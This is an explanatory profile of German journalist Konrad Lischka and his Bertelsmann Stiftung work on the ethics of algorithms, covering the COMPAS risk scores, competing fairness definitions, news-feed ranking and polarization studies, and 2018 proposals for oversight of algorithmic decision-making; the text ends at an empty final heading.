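# Konrad Lischka on algorithmic ethics and AI governance in Germany

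## From technology journalism to the Ethics of Algorithms project

Konrad Lischka is a German journalist and policy analyst who writes about the effects of software on public life. From April 2016 to July 2018 he worked at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation, where he led a project called "Ethik der Algorithmen" (Ethics of Algorithms). The project dealt with software that scores, sorts or makes decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, who gets a loan or which streets the police patrol. Lischka co-wrote three working papers, which the foundation published in English between May 2017 and November 2018. In them he asked who sets the goals of such software, who checks it, and what people can do when it misjudges them. The European Union did not yet have a general law on artificial intelligence (AI) then.

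### Journalism and government

Lischka has written books, essays and blogs on digital society since 1999, according to the short biography in Krüger and Lischka's *Machines in the Service of Humankind* (2018), the last of the three papers. He took a degree in journalism, trained at the Deutsche Journalistenschule, a journalism school in Munich, and became editor-in-chief of *bücher*, a magazine about books. He was then deputy head of Netzwelt, the internet desk of the news site Spiegel Online. He later advised the State Chancellery of North Rhine-Westphalia, the office of the state's head of government, on digital society.

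A Spiegel Online article from January 2013 gives some idea of what Lischka brought to policy work. *Data Protection* (2013), which he wrote with Christian Stöcker, is a question-and-answer guide to the EU data protection law then being drafted, which became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). (European Sources Online, a Cardiff catalogue of writing on the EU, lists it under both names.) There were two versions of the law at the time, one from the European Commissioner Viviane Reding and one from Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green politician in charge of the bill in the European Parliament's civil liberties committee. Albrecht hoped for final approval by the end of that year, but the GDPR has applied only since May 2018.

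Lischka and Stöcker open with a warning from a lawyer, whose firm represented Facebook and Google, that Gmail and Facebook might have to start charging Europeans. They remark that not even the industry associations had gone that far. Then they compare the drafts on consent. Reding wanted to let companies process personal data without consent if they had "legitimate interests" that the person's own rights did not override, an exception the two journalists called "as sweeping as it is vague". Albrecht spelled out what such interests could be. He also refused to count a pre-ticked box, or agreement given to a company that dominates its market, as consent.

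The other half of the guide covers supervision. Under the Commission's plan, a company with several European offices would answer to the authority in the country of its European headquarters, which for Facebook meant Ireland. Lischka and Stöcker grant that this would give companies a single contact and more legal certainty. But users would have to seek help abroad, and companies could settle wherever supervision was weakest, much as Apple and Amazon already sold e-books from low-tax Luxembourg. To address this, Albrecht proposed a European board that could overrule a national authority by a two-thirds majority.

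This is a news explainer by two people, so it shouldn't be read as a whole political program. But Lischka asked much the same questions about scoring software a few years later: on what basis may someone use data about a person, and is whoever oversees that use independent and powerful enough to do so?

### The foundation and the project

The Bertelsmann Stiftung is based in Gütersloh, North Rhine-Westphalia. It is one of Europe's largest operating foundations, according to mySociety's *Felix Sieker*, a profile of one of the foundation's project managers. An operating foundation runs its own projects, whereas a grant-making foundation mostly funds other people's. In this case, that meant writing papers, commissioning more from outside researchers, and presenting the results to politicians, companies and the public.

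According to its *Ethics of Algorithms* page, the Bertelsmann Stiftung aims to help design algorithmic systems so that they lead to "more participation for all". It wants the design to be guided by what is socially meaningful, not merely by what is technically possible. In mid-2017 the foundation also used the title "Participation in the Age of Algorithms and Big Data" for the work.

Lischka was project manager in the foundation's digitalization taskforce, where he worked with Ralph Müller-Eiselt, a senior expert. The two co-signed the prefaces of the early papers, and Lischka took the photographs for some of the covers. He also argued the project's case in public. In May 2017, he and Stöcker gave a talk at re:publica, a large internet conference in Berlin, on what researchers know about filter bubbles, the idea that personalized feeds show people only what they already agree with. DemoResilDigital's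 *Discussion at the re:publica 18* records that he returned a year later for a panel on the digital public sphere, which Stöcker moderated.

His name appears on so many of the publications that it is easy to credit him with too much. He co-wrote these three:

- Lischka and Klingel (2017), in *When Machines Judge People*, collected nine international cases of software that assesses people or places, from court risk scores to university admissions.
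- Lischka and Stöcker wrote *The Digital Public*, on how software that ranks posts and news affects public debate. The English edition dates from January 2018.
- Krüger and Lischka gathered possible remedies. Julia Krüger is an independent social scientist in Berlin. The paper came out in November 2018, four months after Lischka had left, but many of its web references carry access dates from April and May of that year, so he probably did much of the work while still in his post.

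Other people wrote the rest of the series. In *Calculated participation*, Kilian Vieth and Ben Wagner (2017) proposed a short questionnaire for estimating how strongly a given system could affect people's chances in society. It covers seven characteristics of the system and its setting, and produces a relative measure of possible impact, good or bad, rather than a grade for quality. The higher the impact, the more accountability the system's operators owe, so software that steers police patrols requires more than software that prices car insurance by driving style. The legal notice lists Lischka and Müller-Eiselt as "responsible for content", which is a publisher's role rather than an author's.

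The same caution applies to the computer scientist Katharina Zweig's 2018 paper on sources of failure in algorithmic decision-making, because the analysis is hers. Lischka and Müller-Eiselt had announced a paper on that theme in June 2017, and Zweig's was out by May 2018, while Lischka still led the project. Another 2018 paper from the project, by Schulz and Dreyer, examined what the GDPR does and does not do about such systems. Lischka had covered the law when it was a draft.

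Carla Hustedt succeeded Lischka. She signed the preface to the November 2018 paper as project manager and headed the project until April 2021, according to reframe[Tech]'s *Carla Hustedt*, a biography on one of the foundation's technology sites. Under her, the project had four researchers and three tasks, which DWIH New York's *Bertelsmann Stiftung* lists as informing the public, structuring the debate and testing solutions. One of those solutions was the Algo.Rules, a set of nine design rules released after Lischka's tenure.

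### What the project studied

An algorithm is a precise series of steps that turns an input into an output. Vieth and Wagner use sorting as an example. An algorithm can put numbers in ascending order by comparing each pair of neighbors, swapping them if they are in the wrong order, and repeating until no swaps are needed. Some programs follow rules that a programmer wrote, while others derive their rules from examples. Software can, for instance, use thousands of labeled pictures to work out which patterns of edges and shading indicate a face.

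Algorithms matter little until someone uses them, so the project studied the whole *algorithmic decision-making (ADM) process*. This includes software that scores, sorts or decides, together with the people, rules and institutions that set its goals and act on its output. Vieth and Wagner include every stage from collecting the data to interpreting the result. A process still counts as ADM if the software only makes a recommendation and an official decides.

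Suppose a city uses a computer program to assign secondary school places. Families list the schools they would like, and the program matches as many children as it can to the places available. The ADM process includes the program, the officials who chose "as many children as possible" as the goal, the data on families' wishes, the rules for using those data, and whatever parents can do about a bad result.

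The child stands to gain or lose *participation* (in German, *Teilhabe*), a person's real chance to share in society. Later English papers in the series call it "social inclusion". Vieth and Wagner define it as both an equal political part in forming opinions and making decisions and a fair share in what a society has achieved, such as housing, health care, education and work. They add that everyone needs a minimum of material resources for participation to mean much, and they hold the state and the community responsible for continually enabling people to use their opportunities.

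Krüger and Lischka use school places to show one reason why inspecting a program's code is not enough. Somebody has to decide which problem the program is there to solve. If a city has too few places at good schools, a better matching program will distribute them more neatly but leave the shortage as large as before. The code could be flawless whether the city is improving its schools or only the way it rations them.

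The next difficulty is measurement, because a computer cannot rank posts on a social network by "relevance" until someone has turned relevance into a number. Krüger and Lischka note that the operator could count comments and other positive reactions, measure how long people spend reading, or look at how varied the people who share a post are. A machine can handle any of these, given the data, but they reflect very different ideas of relevance. Vieth and Wagner conclude that the choice of a suitable algorithm, the translation of a question into something measurable and the data all usually matter more for participation than the mathematics does.

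People then use the result, sometimes for a purpose nobody intended. Chicago had a list that estimated a person's risk of involvement in a crime. It was meant for prevention, but the police used it to investigate crimes. Krüger and Lischka cite this as a failure that no improvement in the software could have ruled out. They want to know whether an agency has enough staff, whether they understand what a prediction means, and whether their superiors leave them free in practice to override it. They also object to the common claim that algorithms make decisions about our lives, because it hides the people who are responsible.

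Defining the subject this widely makes it harder to study. An outsider with access to a program and some old data can test it without fieldwork, but finding out how a police force treats a list takes interviews, internal records and considerable cooperation from the police. Still, the Chicago case is a strong argument against studying only the code, because the harm there came from the way the police used the list.

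### The premise of 2017

Lischka and Klingel wrote in 2017 that strong AI, meaning machines with intentions and consciousness, existed only in literature and film. They said that people nonetheless think of such machines when they hear "AI", for example HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or Wintermute from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. The systems in their case studies were programs for specific problems, with neither intentions nor consciousness. Organizations had used them for years to sort people into categories, with little debate about whether the methods were fair or whether anyone could check and correct them. Lischka and Klingel suspected that there was so little debate because the software looked nothing like the AI in films.

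They cited figures to show that automated evaluation of people was no longer marginal. In the UK and the United States, automated procedures were the first to evaluate up to 70 percent of job applicants, an upper bound from a 2014 newspaper report rather than an average. Judges in nine US states received software predictions about defendants during criminal proceedings. The FBI compared pictures of suspects with 411 million images from driving license, passport and visa records. The argument doesn't depend on the exact share of applicants, since even a crude score from a machine that understands nothing can keep someone from getting a job.

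Lischka had held this view for some time. The 2017 paper refers at this point to a June 2015 post on his blog, published almost a year before he joined the foundation. The post's German title begins "How the AI debate goes wrong". The paper's premise defines strong AI by consciousness and intention, so more capable software does not refute it. The paper's description of AI as a collection of programs for specific problems was fair in 2017 but no longer covers the field, because one general-purpose language model can now do many kinds of work.

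Lischka and Klingel argued against treating all algorithms as equally alarming. Spelling checkers and navigation systems also run on algorithms, but they cannot mark someone as a bad credit risk or a likely criminal. Society's demands on a system should depend on its consequences for individuals, their basic rights and society as a whole.

Germany was late to adopt algorithmic decision-making. In the preface, Lischka and Müller-Eiselt reported that only 60 of the country's 1,000 largest companies used computer-controlled candidate selection in 2016. German courts used no software to predict risk, and border control used automated face recognition at only seven airports, according to a 2015 federal police count. They inferred that the country could still choose how to use algorithms and learn from others' mistakes.

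That seems right, but a survey of three indicators is rather thin. The same paper mentions that German police forces had already adopted software that predicts where crimes will occur. By late 2018, Krüger and Lischka could also cite a trial of face and behavior recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station and software for identifying the accents of asylum applicants. So public agencies were already making some of the choices, one system at a time.

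Lischka and Müller-Eiselt also wanted a debate about whether to use such systems at all. Where a society has decided to carry risks together, they wrote, ADM processes must not turn them back into individual risks. On this view, some systems would be wrong even if they made no errors. In insurance, for example, the lucky help pay for the unlucky when everyone pays into one pool on the same terms. A precise score for each member lets the insurer charge the unlucky more, and the more accurate the score, the less risk the members share.

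## The 2017 studies: software that assesses people and software that ranks the news

Germany had little experience of its own with scoring software, so Lischka and Klingel looked mostly abroad. They drew on academic evaluations, government audits and press investigations of nine cases, most of them American, and tested no software themselves. They asked the same questions about each case: what the software produces, which data it uses, what happens to people as a result, and whether anyone has checked. They then picked one problem from each case that needs to be fixed.

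| What to put right | Case |
|---|---|
| Make sure that wrong predictions can come to light (falsifiability) | Reoffending scores in US courts |
| Make sure that people use the software for its intended purpose | Chicago police list of people at risk of violence |
| Ask whether the measure suits the problem at all | Predictions of lead poisoning in Chicago |
| Find sound ways to measure social concepts | Poverty maps from satellite images |
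| Evaluate the whole system, side effects included | FBI face recognition |
| Keep a variety of systems in use | Online personality tests for job applicants |
| Let independent outsiders check | University admissions in France |
| Consider how software and society affect each other | Burglary forecasts by area |
| Prevent use for unrelated purposes | Credit scores in the United States |

As Lischka and Klingel note, the faults often occur together. They chose the cases to illustrate the faults, so we can't use the collection to estimate how common any fault is.

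One of the nine cases is more of a success than a failure. Researchers at Stanford trained a neural network to estimate poverty from satellite images, and its estimates of household wealth in Rwandan villages correlated with survey results at 0.75, compared with 0.62 for a method based on mobile phone data. Lischka and Klingel thought it helped that development experts had long agreed on how to measure poverty, which gave the software a clear target. In the lead poisoning case, acting on the predictions was harder than making them. Software could identify which homes Chicago should inspect first, but in 2015 the city had only eleven inspectors and three nurses for the job, a quarter of the staff it had in 2010.

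### The COMPAS score

Lischka and Klingel's first case is COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. Courts in many US states use such predictions when deciding on bail or early release. The Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis said that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community.

The program uses the answers to 137 questions. Some come from police files, others from a questionnaire that covers, for example, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs and whether the defendant thinks a hungry person has a right to steal. COMPAS turns the answers into raw scores, using weights that Northpointe doesn't publish. It then compares the raw scores with those of 7,381 offenders in US prisons in 2004 and 2005. The final score, from 1 to 10, is the tenth of that group that the defendant would fall into. In its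 manual, Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. An 8 therefore ranks the defendant against other offenders and doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending.

In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. Of those whom COMPAS had marked as likely to reoffend, 61 percent were arrested again, including for minor offenses. For violent crime the figure was 20 percent. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high score.

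Lischka and Klingel describe 61 percent as slightly better than chance, but that depends on how many defendants reoffend overall. If half do, picking people at random would be right 50 percent of the time. If only one defendant in ten went on to commit a violent crime, the 20 percent figure would be twice as good as guessing, though the software would still be wrong about four out of five people it picked out.

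The authors worried most about mistakes that never come to light. If the score is too low and the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the police record it and the developers can learn from it. But if the score is too high and the judge sends the person to prison, nobody will know that he or she would have stayed out of trouble on probation. Prison may also make the prediction come true, because people meet other criminals there. If the developers then train the next version on these records, it starts out with a bias that the last version helped to create.

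The strength of this loop depends on how judges use the scores. The German original, *Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten* (2017), says "let us assume" that judges lean toward prison when the score is high, which the English edition renders as "it is accepted". The German wording is safer, since the passage is an argument and offers no sentencing data. The loop also cannot have been complete in Broward County, because ProPublica could count false alarms only because many people with high scores were free and had the chance to prove them wrong. Lischka and Klingel suggest that courts could give more people that chance by responding to a high score with probation and close supervision.

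Scores may also keep people out of prison. Virginia introduced them in 2002, and by 2014 its judges were giving almost half of nonviolent offenders an alternative to prison. The state's prison population grew by 5 percent after 2005, compared with 31 percent in the decade before, though other changes could also explain the slowdown.

Employers can miss their mistakes in the same way. Kyle Behm, an American student who had returned to university after treatment for bipolar disorder, applied for part-time jobs and was turned down by seven employers that used similar online personality tests. If he had become an excellent employee somewhere else, none of the seven would have found out. Wrongly rejecting someone for a low-wage job costs a company very little, so it has little reason to look for such mistakes.

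### Two definitions of fairness

Flores and colleagues (2016) defended COMPAS against ProPublica. They argued that Black defendants reoffended at a higher rate overall, so the difference in results came from the behavior of defendants and of the justice system and was "not assessment bias". On this view, scores are fair if people with the same score reoffend equally often, whatever their race. ProPublica had instead examined whether people who do not reoffend are equally likely to get a high score, whatever their race.

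Both sound reasonable, but a score usually can't satisfy both. In an example with invented numbers, 60 percent of the people in each group who will reoffend get a high score, and 60 percent of the people in each group with a high score reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, have a high score | 300 | 180 |
| All people with a high score | 500 | 300 |
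| False alarms | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Share of these with a false alarm | 40% | 17% |

A high score means exactly the same in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get one. The arithmetic holds in general. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders whom the score catches, and *h* the share of high scores that prove right, then:

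false alarm rate = *c* × (1 − *h*)/*h* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *c* and *h* the same for both groups, the group with the higher *p* must have the higher false alarm rate. We could equalize the rates by giving high scores to 280 harmless people in group B instead of 120, raising its false alarm rate to 40 percent. But then only 180 of its 460 high scores (39 percent) would be right, so a high score would mean something different in each group. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend equally often or the score makes no mistakes.

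Flores and colleagues therefore had a point, since unequal false alarms don't by themselves show that someone built the score badly. The score could still be unfair, because the reoffending rate in such data comes from arrests and charges. If the police watch one group more closely, its rate goes up even if its behavior is the same.

Lischka and Klingel concluded that someone has to choose between the definitions, and that society should debate the choice before a court uses the score. In the United States, the debate began only after courts had used such software for years. Until then, a few designers had made the choice for everyone, and it looked like a technical matter.

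### Who could check

The French case shows how hard it can be to find out what choice the designers made. In 2015 a state system called Admission Post Bac distributed about 740,000 school leavers among more than 11,000 courses. Applicants could rank up to 24 courses. If a course had too many applicants, the system favored those from the local school district, then those who had ranked the course higher, and finally drew lots. Applicants from the districts around Paris therefore had a better chance at the city's prestigious universities than those from Marseille or Lyon, whatever their grades. Since housing near Paris is expensive, the rule also favored families with money.

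Droits des lycéens, an organization representing high school students, asked for the program's code in January 2016. The education ministry released it in October, on paper and without explaining the variables. The group put it online and asked volunteers to help decipher it. Lischka and Klingel concede that applicants who know the criteria can manipulate the process, for instance by ranking popular courses higher than they really want them. The two could still accept independent checks without full publication, but not secrecy.

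They write at the end of the paper that their whole analysis was possible only because outsiders had been able to examine the systems. They name ProPublica, Droits des lycéens and the US Government Accountability Office, which criticized the FBI's testing of its face recognition system. The FBI had checked how often a list of 50 candidates included the right person (86 percent of the time), but never how often the system suggested an innocent person.

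That goes a little too far, since some of the evidence in the paper comes from developers. Employees of Predpol, which sells crime forecasts, reported that its software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did. But they had compared it with only four analysts, and an outside evaluation of a different program found no sign that the program reduced crime. The contrast supports the paper's broader point that society shouldn't have to rely on sellers' claims about their own software.

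### How platforms turn reactions into relevance

In *The Digital Public*, their study of public debate, Lischka and Stöcker (2018) dealt with intermediaries, their term for services such as Google and Facebook that pass on other people's content and sort it by algorithm. Over 57 percent of German internet users kept up with current events through such services. Only 6 percent called social networks their most important news source, according to Lischka and Stöcker's 2017 summary, *The digital public*. In that summary, they wrote that intermediaries had "neither a large nor defining influence" on public opinion, but in the 2018 abstract they called the influence large but not defining, which fits the usage figures better.

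Facebook had published parts of how its News Feed worked, though not how much each signal counted. Put together, they give roughly this procedure:

1. The system collects the posts that a user could see, from friends and from pages that the user follows.
2. It records how people react to them: likes, comments, shares, time spent looking, and how soon they come back after following a link.
3. It gives extra weight to people and sources that the user often interacts with, and to formats that the user tends to like, such as photos.
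4. It puts the posts that seem most likely to interest the user at the top.
5. The user reacts to what is at the top, and the system uses those reactions for the next ranking.

Ranking posts by users' reactions depends heavily on what those reactions mean. Facebook used to treat hiding a post as a sign of dislike, until it noticed in 2015 that 5 percent of users did 85 percent of the hiding. A survey showed that these people were quite happy with their feeds. They were hiding posts to tidy up, the way others delete old e-mails.

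The last step makes it hard to say who is in control, because nobody can click on a post they never saw. The company also influences the reactions it measures. When Facebook began suggesting friends in 2008, the number of new links between users nearly doubled, and those links then affected what people saw.

Liking a post takes almost no thought, and platforms try to keep it that easy. Lischka and Stöcker use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and argue that platforms mostly measure the fast kind, along with its biases. One is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who clicks on stories about crimes by immigrants will see more of them, and may come to think such crimes are more common than they are. Another is confirmation bias, the tendency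 to accept whatever fits one's existing beliefs.

Stieglitz and Dang-Xuan (2012) analyzed 5,636 Facebook posts by German political parties and found that the more negative a post was, the more comments it received. They found no such effect for positive posts. If a ranking system counts comments as a sign of relevance, angry posts spread further, even though nobody programmed it to favor anger. Lischka and Stöcker based this explanation on separate studies of each step, so it is plausible but not demonstrated.

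### Filter bubbles and polarization

They were more cautious about filter bubbles than many people in the public debate. A 2015 study by Facebook employees found that the site's ranking made conservatives 5 percent and liberals 8 percent less likely to see news from the other political side, and that users' own choices mattered more. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci objected that this comparison played down the effect of the ranking. Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) studied 50,000 American internet users and found that the articles people reached through social media and search were more politically segregated than those they read by going straight to a news site. These channels also showed people more opposing views, and both effects were modest.

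The findings of Boxell and colleagues (2017) are perhaps the hardest to reconcile with blaming the internet for polarization. Between 1996 and 2012, polarization in the United States rose by 0.38 points on their index among people aged 75 and over, but by only 0.05 among adults under 40, who use the internet far more. Lischka and Stöcker concluded that ranking can increase polarization, at least among some users, in combination with people's own choices, psychology and the political system. Lischka (2017) answered the question of what such services do to people with "Es ist kompliziert" (it's complicated) in his slides from October 2017, *Wie algorithmisch sortierte Intermediäre wirken*.

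Their recommendations followed from that uncertainty. Above all, they wanted independent researchers to get access to platform data. They also wanted users to be able to choose between several ranking methods, and platforms to develop measures of relevance other than engagement. They further suggested professional ethics for developers, a self-regulatory body modeled on the German Press Council, and research into designs that make people think before they share.

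### What later experiments found

Lischka and Stöcker rejected a purely chronological feed as impractical because there are too many posts. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed for three months and compared them with users who kept the normal one (Guess et al., 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes, including polarization, did not measurably change.

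Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the filter bubble idea directly. For some of 23,377 Facebook users, they cut content from like-minded sources by about a third, and again found no measurable effect on polarization. These results count against the simple claim that the feed makes people extreme. But the experiments covered only three months of one very heated campaign, and they changed the participants' feeds without changing those of the people around them. Meta also made emergency changes to its normal ranking during that period, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

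In January 2024 the Bertelsmann Stiftung still wrote on its *Use Cases* page that recommendation algorithms play "a significant role" in the polarization of debates on social networks. That doesn't necessarily contradict the Meta studies, since debates can become nastier without anyone changing their mind. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological one for about 800 users in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). The engagement-based ranking favored angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. This is good evidence for Lischka and Stöcker's claim that engagement is a poor measure of what people value.

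Hostile posts also seem to have a small effect on how people feel about the other political party. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help. For ten days during the 2024 US campaign, 1,256 participants saw either more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. Seeing fewer made them about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. We don't know how long the change lasts.

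Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a possible reason why switching an algorithm off did so little in the Meta studies. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted toward conservative positions on several issues, such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Their dislike of the other party did not measurably change. Moving the other way had no comparable effect on opinions. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after leaving the algorithmic feed.

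## The 2018 proposals for oversight and the right to object

Lischka's 2017 papers mostly described problems with algorithms. *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen* (Krüger and Lischka 2018), whose German edition came out in May 2018, collected proposals for solving them. Most of the proposals came from other people, including lawyers, computer scientists and campaigners. Krüger and Lischka sorted them, identified who would have to act, and noted how far each had been developed, labelling many only as an "idea". In a short summary, *What strategies are needed to ensure machines serve humankind?*, they presented the collection as an answer to fatalism about technology.

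### Four demands

Krüger and Lischka's paper discusses New York City's program for allocating high school places. Families rank schools, schools apply their admission criteria, and the program matches pupils to schools. Krüger and Lischka report that the number of pupils without a place fell from 31,000 to 3,000 in the program's first year. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, economists who helped design the program, describe the 3,000 in *The New York City High School Match* (2005) as pupils who got none of the schools they had chosen, which is less drastic than having no place.

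The first demand is that a system's optimization goal be compatible with social norms. The city's Independent Budget Office found that the program gave many more pupils a school they wanted than the old procedure had. But the program also tended to put pupils with below-average grades in schools with below-average ratings. It was working as intended, but families' wishes depend partly on where they live, some schools favor children from nearby, and the better schools are often in wealthier areas. Krüger and Lischka think a city could reasonably aim either to fulfill families' wishes or to make education depend less on a child's background. They want citizens, especially the affected families, to have a say in the choice.

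Someone must then check that the system meets its goal. In the face recognition trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, software compared passers-by with photos of wanted people. About 160,000 passengers use the station each day, so if the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, the police would stop roughly 1,600 innocent people a day. The operators can set the software to flag fewer people, but then it will miss more wanted people.

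The third demand is for a variety of systems and operators. If every employer uses the same test, a person it misjudges has nowhere else to apply. Variety also lets people compare systems and find errors. Krüger and Lischka expected the market to work against variety, because software costs little to apply to more cases and the companies with the most users get the most data to improve it. They wanted the state to open up data sets and use its own purchases to promote open standards. A city needs only one system for allocating school places, so variety there could only mean trying out rival matching rules before choosing one.

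Finally, they wanted laws without gaps, authorities with enough expertise, and people who know enough to defend themselves. New York decided in late 2017 to set up a task force to review the city's algorithms. The lawyer Julia Powles doubted that it could review them effectively, because the city published no figures on what it spent on such software and the law gave the task force little power over the suppliers.

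A city could meet all four demands and still overlook the shortage of good places that Krüger and Lischka warn about. Suppose 100 children want to go to a good school with 40 places, and all of them list a weak school with 60 places second. A perfect program can give every child a school on their list, so the city can report a success rate of 100 percent without adding a classroom. Choosing by grades, distance or lottery changes which children get into the good school, but 60 will always go to the weak one. But the program could also help expose the shortage if the city published that 100 families had wanted the 40 places.

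### How much scrutiny a system needs

Krüger and Lischka discuss five features that affect how much scrutiny a system needs and how hard the scrutiny is to provide. The last column shows how they apply to New York.

| Feature | More scrutiny if | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on participation | The operator is powerful and people can't avoid the system | High: the city allocates the places |
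| Goals and evaluation | The operator alone sets the goals and judges success | The city sets the goals, but an independent office has evaluated the results |
| Complexity and change | The system learns or changes often | Low: the matching follows a fixed procedure |
| Automation | The result takes effect without human judgment | High: the program's result is the child's place |
| Security | Outsiders can manipulate the data or the decision rules | Fairly low: families gain little by hiding their real wishes |

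It can be hard to judge how automated a decision is. Polish employment agencies used software to sort unemployed people into categories. Staff could overrule it but rarely did, partly because justifying a different decision took time. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard unless the reviewer has the time and freedom to disagree.

### The instruments

Krüger and Lischka proposed that developers and operators start by using a matrix to document whose interests are at stake and which goals serve them. Software that assigns hospital beds, for example, could aim for full wards, higher payments from insurers, better care or a good reputation. For school places, the matrix might list families, schools and the city alongside goals such as fulfilled wishes, mixed classes, short journeys and additional places. They saw that a developer might leave out inconvenient interests, but they hadn't settled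 who would check.

The operator would then publish an impact assessment, modeled on the environmental reports for construction projects. It would state the system's goals, the quality of its data, the expected error rate and likely side effects. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst had suggested comparing several algorithms in such an assessment. New York could have shown parents in advance how grades, distance and a lottery would each distribute their children. The long paper leaves open whether the assessment should be voluntary or required by law. Krüger and Lischka call it mandatory in a shorter German chapter, *Was zu tun ist, damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen*.

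Whoever collects training data would label it with its origin, known biases and limits on use, much as food producers document which farm an egg came from. Even accurate data can mislead. Krüger and Lischka imagine a company that searches its records from the 1970s to the 1990s for the traits of successful managers. It would find that most were men who had done military service, and that none was a certified Scrum master, a role in a newer method of managing software projects. In New York, a label might warn that school ratings partly reflect the wealth of the neighborhood.

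Operators would also have to tell people that a system is assessing them and how it reached its result. One option is a *counterfactual explanation*, which gives the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome. A bank could tell a rejected applicant what income would have been enough. A school authority could tell a family that a home 300 meters closer would have secured the place. The family could then check whether the authority had measured correctly, but they wouldn't learn whether distance is a fair criterion. Krüger and Lischka note that such explanations can also easily leave biased data undiscovered.

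Legislators would have to remove legal obstacles to outside checks. Researchers often test a closed system by comparing many inputs with the results, which can require automated queries or invented user accounts. Operators' terms usually forbid both. Volunteers can donate their own results instead. AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog group funded by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, tried this with Google searches during the 2017 German election campaign. It had up to 600 donors a day and found little personalization apart from regional differences. The donors weren't representative, so Krüger and Lischka wanted to require operators to allow standardized research in certain fields. If a system has to stay secret, a closed group of experts could inspect it in confidence, which they call *qualified transparency*.

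People who disagree with a decision could demand a human review, give their side and appeal. Operators would have to keep records good enough to reconstruct what happened, so that parents could show, for instance, that the authority had used an old address. This is the least developed part of the paper. Krüger and Lischka admit that the international debate offered little concrete guidance on how to organize objections. They don't say how quickly an operator must respond, which matters a great deal when a child needs a school by September. They also don't discuss what happens when one family's successful objection takes a place from another child.

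A public agency for algorithmic systems would classify systems by risk, set standards and identify those that need an audit, a certificate or a ban. Most of the experts Krüger and Lischka cite wanted the agency mainly to advise. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt also wanted dangerous algorithms to need its approval before they went on sale. Watchdog groups would receive public funding to add to this work. In Australia, such groups had collected and publicized cases of people wrongly told to repay welfare benefits after a program made at least 20,000 incorrect judgments.

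Legislators would also give associations and the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency the right to take group legal action, which the agency did not have in 2018. Experts who reviewed Germany's equal treatment law in 2016 had suggested that the agency could ask a court to declare a practice unlawful even if it knew of no individual victim. Victims could later use the judgment as evidence in their own cases. In schools, such an action could target a discriminatory distance rule itself rather than one child's result.

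### Why individual rights are not enough

Group action matters because one person usually can't see a pattern. In a German experiment that Krüger and Lischka cite, applicants with a German name had to send five applications on average to get an interview, and those with a Turkish name had to send seven. If we treat these figures as chances of one in five and one in seven, 33 percent of applicants with a German name will have no interview after five applications, compared with 46 percent of those with a Turkish name. So an applicant with a Turkish name and five rejections can't tell whether employers have discriminated. The researchers could tell because they compared many applications. People made the decisions in that study, but the same difficulty arises with software.

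An explanation may not help a rejected applicant detect discrimination. A program that has no data on ethnic origin can still infer it from postal codes, and the applicant will learn only that their postal code counted against them. Krüger and Lischka suggest training a second program to guess people's origin from the remaining data. If it succeeds, those data still contain information about origin. But only someone with data on many people can run this test.

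Dreyer and Schulz (2018), in *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?*, examined how far the GDPR helps with automated decisions. Article 22 restricts such a decision only if it is based on personal data, no human takes a real part in it, and it has legal or similarly serious effects on the person. Even then, an organization may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. Dreyer and Schulz point out that a company can write its contract so that automation looks necessary. Where the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can state their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

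People also have a right to meaningful information about the "logic involved". Dreyer and Schulz wrote in *The GDPR and algorithmic decision-making* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019) that some lawyers thought this required disclosing the source code, while others thought an abstract description was enough. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, doubted that the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation.

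Dreyer and Schulz found that, on either view, people can use the rights to correct an individual decision, but neither they nor independent researchers can use them to examine the whole system. Data protection authorities can enter offices and inspect programs, but their task is to protect individuals' rights, and some had too few staff. Dreyer and Schulz suggested that these authorities demand impact assessments even for systems outside Article 22, such as those that only advise. The two also looked to consumer and competition law for faster ways to correct a system already in use.

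### Objections and replies

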